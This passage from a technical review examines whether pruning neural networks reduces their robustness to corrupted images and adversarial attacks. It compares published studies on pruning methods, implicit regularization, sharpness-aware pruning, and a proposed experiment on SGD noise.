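In the earlier linear example, gradient descent reached the weights (1, 2) and sign descent reached (1.67, 1.67). Which optimizer is more robust depends on which feature the noise affects. If noise changes the first feature by 1, the prediction changes by 1 under gradient descent and 1.67 under sign descent, so gradient descent is more robust. If noise changes the second feature by 1, the changes are 2 and 1.67, so sign descent is more robust. Spreading the weight more evenly helps when the noise affects the feature gradient descent relies on most, and hurts when it affects the other one.

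When some features are spurious, using more cues helps a network if the easiest cue stops being reliable, as in Vasudeva and colleagues' tests, but it can hurt if that cue stays reliable and the others become noisy. Whether an optimizer's bias makes a network more robust therefore depends on the distribution shift, and the size of any advantage can depend heavily on the step size.

These results also don't directly apply to the pruning study by Liebenwein and colleagues, which tested robustness to corruptions. Even Corrupted CIFAR-10 tests something else, because its corruptions are misleading cues to the label, whereas Liebenwein and colleagues applied the same corruptions to every class.

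## Is weaker implicit regularization the reason pruned networks lose robustness?

Whether a pruned network loses robustness depends on the pruning method, the share of weights removed and the kind of robustness tested. A good explanation has to account for this variation and for the losses that Liebenwein and colleagues found.

### Corrupted images and rare examples

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) used gradual magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights step by step during a single training run. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity (the share of weights removed) and compared them with 30 dense ones. They also tested quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits after training. The table gives their results for a ResNet50 on ImageNet, where the dense networks averaged 76.68% accuracy.

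| Version | Test accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images whose usual label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

A class counts as unevenly affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 5%, about 50 would pass the test by chance, so the result at 30% sparsity is weak evidence. At 70% and 90% sparsity, far more classes passed than chance would explain.

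The last column compares the dense networks' majority label for each image with the compressed networks' majority label. Even 16-bit storage, which barely alters a network, changed the majority label for about 2,000 of the 50,000 test images. Many of these images are probably so ambiguous that any two groups of networks would disagree about them.

Dense networks correctly classified only about 40% of the images affected by pruning. In one study, 85 participants judged that 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label and that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab. Both figures were 9% for the other images. But the affected images were no more likely to be blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted, so pruning may harm unusual images and corrupted images for different reasons.

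At 90% sparsity, the pruned networks' accuracy on clean images was 5.3% lower than the dense networks', in relative terms. On ImageNet-C, the relative drop ranged from 7.7% for changes in brightness to 40.1% for shot noise. Pruning therefore reduced accuracy only slightly more under brightness changes than on clean images, but much more under noise.

*A Winning Hand* tests whether the pruning method makes a difference. Its experiments cover five networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 50% to 95% of the weights removed, and compare each pruned network with a dense one of the same design. The last column shows how average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C changed.

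| Method | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Prune once after training, then train further | Falls, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Remove weights throughout training | Falls, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Train, prune, return the remaining weights to their values early in training, and train again in repeated cycles | Rises moderately |
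| Learning-rate rewinding | The same cycles, but keep the trained weights and restart only the step-size schedule | Rises moderately |
| Edge-popup | Leave the random starting weights as they are and learn which ones to remove | Rises more |
| Biprop | Like edge-popup, but with binary weights | Rises more |

The two rewinding methods matched or slightly exceeded the dense networks' clean accuracy. Edge-popup and biprop sometimes fell slightly below it, although their accuracy on corrupted images rose. The team also added wave patterns of different frequencies to the images. In an eight-layer convolutional network with 80% of its weights removed, edge-popup and biprop reduced the error by up to 50 percentage points for some patterns. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning increased it by about 10 points for some patterns.

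These results are hard to reconcile with those of Liebenwein and colleagues, who essentially used learning-rate rewinding, the procedure that improved robustness in *A Winning Hand*. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. An average over 15 corruptions can rise even if accuracy on one or two of them falls, whereas Liebenwein and colleagues calculated a separate prune potential for each corruption. The networks also differed in size.

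### Adversarial attacks

In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) report that light pruning makes networks harder to attack. They removed 10% of the filters from a ResNet56 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned it for 200 epochs. Its accuracy under attack rose from 21.60% to 25.28%, and its clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points. For VGG16, however, accuracy under attack fell by 2.2 points.

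The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Here the amount was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The method is weak because the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

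Some of Jordao and Pedrini's other results suggest that this weakness matters. When they removed a single filter without retraining, accuracy under attack rose for about 80% of the filters they tried, allowing for a drop of up to one percentage point in clean accuracy. Almost any small change to the network seems to interfere with the attack. When they tested the pruned and unpruned networks on attack images built for each other, each classified about a third correctly, so neither was clearly harder to fool.

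They also tested a ResNet50 on ImageNet-C after pruning filters and fine-tuning for 12 epochs. Accuracy rose by 1.14 points on corrupted images and by 3.15 points on clean ones, so the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy widened by about two points. By the excess-error measure of Liebenwein and colleagues, the pruned network was less robust than the unpruned one.

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger test, a standard collection of attacks called AutoAttack, with the same limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value. The networks had adversarial training before and after pruning. The table shows results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with two existing pruning methods, HARP and HYDRA. Both learn an importance score for each weight by measuring the loss under attack, and HARP also learns how much to remove from each layer.

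| Weights removed | HARP, clean | HARP, attacked | HYDRA, clean | HYDRA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.26% | 48.86% | 80.73% | 47.55% |
| 90% | 81.62% | 49.47% | 80.85% | 46.76% |
| 95% | 82.88% | 48.29% | 80.83% | 42.95% |
| 99% | 80.72% | 42.24% | 80.51% | 36.10% |

Raising sparsity from 80% to 99% hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by 6.6 points with HARP and 11.5 points with HYDRA. Parameter count isn't the only factor, because at 99% sparsity the two methods leave the same number of weights and almost the same clean accuracy, yet HARP is six points more accurate under attack.

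### A proof that pruning can't hurt

The title of Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, seems to contradict these results. Their subject is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn rewards. An attacker can change the agent's observations by up to ε. The team proves that the reward lost to the worst such attack is at most a constant times L̃ε. If the activation functions have slopes of at most 1, L̃ is a product over the layers:

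L̃ = Πₗ min(‖Wₗ‖_F, √(‖Wₗ‖₁ · ‖Wₗ‖_∞))

For each weight matrix W, ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared weights, ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute weights, and ‖W‖_∞ is the largest row sum of absolute weights. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these norms, so pruning can't increase L̃.

But lowering the upper bound on the damage doesn't necessarily reduce the damage. Suppose a network copies its input x to two hidden units and outputs 10 times the first minus 9 times the second, so its output is x. Removing the weight of −9 lowers L̃ from about 19 to about 14, but that weight was cancelling most of the other's effect. Without it, the output becomes 10x, and the network is ten times as sensitive to changes in its input.

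The proof also applies only while the remaining weights stay fixed. As Pedley and colleagues point out, further training can make those weights larger and raise L̃ again. So the result doesn't contradict the law of robustness, which concerns small networks that still have to fit noisy data.

In three simulated movement tasks, the team found that pruning improved certified robustness (the guarantee based on this kind of limit) by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the reward earned without an attack. They also attacked the agents directly and report that moderate sparsity often gave the best balance between performance and robustness.

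### Removing features that don't transfer

Pruning can also target weights that might fail on new kinds of data. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) trained on several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, and tested on a domain not used in training. For each weight, they compared the sign of the gradient across the training domains. The method tends to keep a weight if the signs agree, because moving it in one direction then lowers the loss in every domain. It tends to remove a weight if the signs conflict, because the weight may represent something specific to one domain.

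Sazdar and colleagues report that networks with 40% of their weights removed were more accurate on unseen domains than the dense networks. Networks with 80% removed kept over 98% of the dense networks' accuracy, which would mean a fall from 70% to no lower than 68.6%.

This counts against a general rule that fewer parameters mean less robustness, but it doesn't show that sparsity alone helps, because the method uses information about domains to decide what to remove. The team also cites a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the random-label experiment), which found that even a biased dense network contains smaller networks that do better on shifted data. On that view, SGD had learned both reliable and unreliable features, and good pruning separated them.

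### Pruning as a source of noise

The fifth premise of the pruning argument is that removing parameters weakens regularization. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, found that pruning can instead strengthen it. Each time pruning removes filters, the rest of the network has to adapt to a sudden change in its internal signals. This resembles dropout, a form of regularization.

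They measured the disturbance, or instability, as the share of test accuracy lost immediately after pruning, so a fall from 80% to 60% is an instability of 25%. They then let the network recover and recorded its final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks with greater instability tended to reach higher final accuracy. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Removing the largest filters, which does the most immediate damage, could lead to better final accuracy than removing the smallest.

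To test whether pruning had to shrink the network to improve generalization, the team set the same filters to zero for 50 batches and then let them train again. The final accuracy was very similar to that after permanent removal. Adding random noise to the weights for 1,105 batches, or about three epochs, also raised accuracy substantially. So pruning improved generalization in these networks by temporarily disturbing them rather than by reducing the parameter count.

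Less stable pruning also led to flatter minima. By Ma and Ying's inequality, this could make the network less sensitive to its input, but Bartoldson and colleagues' main experiments don't include corrupted or adversarial images. One of their flatness measures concerns "changes in the inputs", but it tracks how much the gradient varies between examples.

The experiments removed only 42% of VGG11's parameters and 46% of ResNet18's, and disturbing the network stopped helping when the disturbance was too large. Most runs used Adam without weight decay or data augmentation, partly to make the effect easier to see. With SGD, weight decay and augmentation, less stable pruned networks still generalized better than more stable ones.

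After pruning, a network could still get less implicit regularization from SGD but more regularization from the disturbance. Comparing dense and pruned networks measures only the combined effect, so a loss of robustness is harder to attribute to SGD, and the absence of a loss doesn't prove that SGD's contribution stayed the same.

### Extra training and fewer weights

Double descent suggests that shrinking an overparameterized network should raise its test error, yet moderate pruning often lowers it. Jin and colleagues attribute much of this benefit to the extra training that pruned networks receive, because their full-size VGG16 did as well when given the same extra training. At moderate sparsity, the pruned networks also fit the training data better than the original dense network did.

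At very high sparsity, they found a different benefit. A VGG16 with 99.08% of its weights removed fitted the training data worse than the dense network but had a slightly lower test error. The training loss rose most on examples that the network had predicted badly early in training. Some of these examples have ambiguous or wrong labels, so fitting them less closely can reduce test error.

The team tested this by giving some of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels. Pruning VGG16 to the best sparsity raised its test accuracy by 5.2 points with 15% wrong labels, 16.1 points with 30% and 34.6 points with 60%. The pruned networks mostly stopped fitting the wrong labels while still fitting the correct ones. Making a dense network narrower had a similar effect, which suggests that having fewer weights was responsible.

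Here, fewer parameters mean more regularization, in the sense that the network can memorize less. This limit on capacity is different from SGD's bias toward some of the solutions that fit the training data, and pruning could strengthen the limit while weakening the bias. Jin and colleagues measured test error on ordinary images, so their results don't show what either change does to robustness.

A pruned network's limited ability to memorize exceptions may help explain the uneven damage that Hooker and colleagues found. The limit helps when the exceptions are labelling mistakes but hurts when they are rare, correctly labelled examples, such as images that require a fine distinction between two similar animals. Both kinds of example were more common among the images that pruning affected.

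### What a pruned network inherits

A pruned network usually starts retraining with weights that SGD found in the full network, so it may retain the benefits of that earlier training. If these benefits come from having many parameters, methods that keep the trained weights should preserve robustness best. Weight rewinding should do worse, because it resets the weights to their values from early in training and then trains the much smaller network for almost a full run.

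The results in *A Winning Hand* mostly contradict the idea that keeping SGD-trained weights preserves robustness. Fine-tuning keeps the trained weights and loses robustness, while weight rewinding discards most of what was learned and improves it. Learning-rate rewinding, which also keeps the trained weights, did better than weight rewinding on some wave patterns, so keeping them may help a little. Edge-popup gave larger gains even though SGD trained only the scores used to choose which weights to keep, not the weights themselves.

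This is the best evidence in these studies against the SGD explanation, but it isn't decisive. The rewinding methods add a long training run in every cycle, which the dense networks didn't get. The choice of which weights to keep also carries information from the full network, even when those weights are reset to their initial values. Edge-popup produced more robust networks at high sparsity when the original network was larger. Extra parameters can therefore help by giving the pruning method more weights to choose from, whether or not they strengthen SGD's implicit bias.

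Under Jordao and Pedrini's one-step attack, fine-tuning a pruned ResNet56 raised accuracy by 3.7 points. Training the same pruned architecture from new random weights raised it by 1.6 or 3.6 points, depending on the length of training. Little or none of the apparent gain required inherited weights, although the attack is too weak to show that the gain was real.

### Five explanations compared

These results suggest five possible reasons why a pruned network might be less robust. They make different predictions:

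| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| SGD regularizes a smaller network less | The gap between dense and pruned networks shrinks if the implicit effect is removed from both |
| The pruned network has too little capacity | A small dense network is equally fragile, and no pruning method avoids the loss at high sparsity |
| Retraining changes the solution | A full-size network loses as much robustness after the same retraining |
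| Pruning damages rarely used features | The loss is concentrated in unusual images and certain corruptions, and training on similar images repairs it |
| The method removes the wrong weights | Methods that leave the same number of weights differ in robustness |

The choice of pruning method is the best-supported explanation. In *A Winning Hand*, some methods raised robustness and others lowered it at the same sparsity, and HARP and HYDRA differed by six points at 99% sparsity. But the methods in *A Winning Hand* also differ in how they train, so the choice of which weights to remove may not fully explain their results. HARP and HYDRA are a closer comparison because both used the same adversarial training and the same numbers of epochs.

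Lost capacity is a plausible cause at extreme sparsity. Networks pruned with HARP and HYDRA lost robustness between 95% and 99% sparsity, even though both methods are designed to keep the weights that help withstand attacks. The law of robustness also predicts that small networks lose some smoothness, however they are trained. Lost capacity is a less convincing explanation at moderate sparsity, where several methods produced networks at least as robust as the dense ones. In the original pruning study, a ResNet20 with 15% of its weights could also handle corrupted images if it had been trained on such images.

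The damage to rare features fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that accuracy losses are concentrated in particular classes and corruptions. It would also explain why retraining on corrupted images helped in the original study. Hooker and colleagues' quantization results are another reason to doubt that SGD must be involved. Storing weights with 8 bits removed no parameters and involved no further training, yet it affected 119 classes unevenly, more than twice the number expected by chance. Pruning 30% of the weights gave the same clean accuracy of 76.46% but affected only 68 classes.

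The idea that changes in retraining make pruned networks less robust remains largely untested. Jin and colleagues' control experiment shows that these changes affect clean accuracy, and they could also explain the gains from rewinding. They can't explain all of the lost robustness, because Hooker and colleagues pruned networks within a single training run and still found large drops in accuracy under noise.

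No comparable direct evidence shows that weaker implicit regularization is the cause. If it were, robustness should fall as SGD trains fewer parameters, but weight rewinding is a clear exception. SGD's bias could still affect pruned networks in another way. Barsbey and colleagues found that larger steps during the original training produced networks that were easier to prune and relied less on spurious features. The step size caused these differences, while the parameter count stayed the same.

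### Does sharpness-aware pruning restore robustness?

If pruned networks are fragile because SGD no longer leads them to flat minima, adding an explicit preference for flatness should help. Several methods do this by minimizing the highest loss within a small distance of the current solution, instead of the loss at the solution itself.

S2AP, proposed by Piras and colleagues, applies this idea to importance scores. HARP and HYDRA keep the weights with the highest scores, so a slight change in the scores can alter which weights they keep. At each step, S2AP finds a small change in the scores that raises the loss under attack, then updates the scores to reduce the loss with that change applied. After pruning, it fine-tunes the remaining weights in the same way.

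For the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, S2AP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 1.2 points with HARP and 0.5 to 1.3 points with HYDRA. The gains with HYDRA are all smaller than its standard deviation between runs. The team chose the perturbation size that gave the highest accuracy under attack, which may make the gains look slightly larger.

Sharpness-aware pruning (S2AP) helped a little, but it didn't prevent the loss of robustness at high sparsity. Without S2AP, raising the sparsity from 80% to 99% lowered accuracy under attack by 6.6 points with HARP and 11.5 points with HYDRA. With S2AP, the losses were 7.1 and 11.1 points. If pruning had removed an implicit preference for flatness, adding an explicit preference should have helped more as the network got smaller. The gain from S2AP fell with HARP, from 1.2 points at 80% sparsity to 0.7 at 99%, and rose with HYDRA, from 0.8 to 1.1.

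Adversarial training may hide SGD's own bias, so this isn't a clean test of the SGD explanation. Penalizing sharpness can also improve adversarial robustness in dense networks, so the gains don't show that sharpness was a problem specific to pruned networks. A fair comparison would apply the same penalty to both dense and pruned networks.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, train networks for flatness and sparsity together from the start. Their method repeatedly finds the nearest set of weights with the required sparsity and pulls the current weights towards it, while minimizing the highest loss among nearby weights. This avoids the sudden jump in loss that ordinary pruning causes. They report better generalization and robustness to wrong training labels, common image noise and adversarial noise.

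SAFE avoids disturbing the network, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues found in their experiments that disturbance helps. Both approaches lead to flatter minima, so flatness could be what helps. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2021 analysis, by a different Lee and colleagues, that links the difficulty of training very sparse networks to sharper loss landscapes. Moderate pruning may therefore flatten the solution by disturbing training, while extreme pruning may make flat solutions harder to find.

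### The missing experiment

The experiments described above vary the number of weights, the amount of training or the pruning method, but none also varies SGD's sampling noise. A direct test would train dense and pruned networks with and without that noise and measure how the robustness gap between them changes.

Suppose that, after training with small batches, the dense network classifies 76% of corrupted images correctly and the pruned one 72%, a gap of four points. If full-batch training lowers these figures to 73% and 71%, the gap shrinks to two points, which suggests that the gradient noise from small batches had improved the dense network's robustness more than the pruned one's. If both figures instead fall by three points, the noise improves robustness equally in both networks and doesn't explain the gap.

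Both networks would need to fit the training data and have similar clean accuracy in every condition. The experiment would also need the two controls missing from the original pruning study: a full-size network with the same extra training and a small dense network with as many weights as the pruned one.

If the original network is trained with small batches, its pruned version may keep the benefit of their gradient noise even after full-batch retraining. The experiment should therefore also vary the noise separately in the original training and in retraining. If the SGD explanation is right, the noise in retraining should matter, because that is when SGD trains the smaller network.

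Explicit regularization can then replace the effect of the noise. Geiping and colleagues' gradient penalty is a natural choice because it let full-batch training match the test accuracy of SGD. Adding it at the same strength to the full-batch runs of both networks would show whether the dense network benefits more. If it does, the four-point gap should return, and increasing the penalty for the pruned network alone should then narrow it. The first comparisons should leave out weight decay and data augmentation, which could hide differences in the implicit effect.

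This would still test only the part of implicit regularization that comes from sampling noise. Full-batch gradient descent has its own bias, as the margin and low-rank results show. On very small datasets, researchers could remove that bias too by drawing random networks until one fits the training data, as Peleg and Hein did at several widths. Testing those networks on noisy digits would show whether extra width makes a typical network that fits the data more robust, or only the ones that gradient descent finds.
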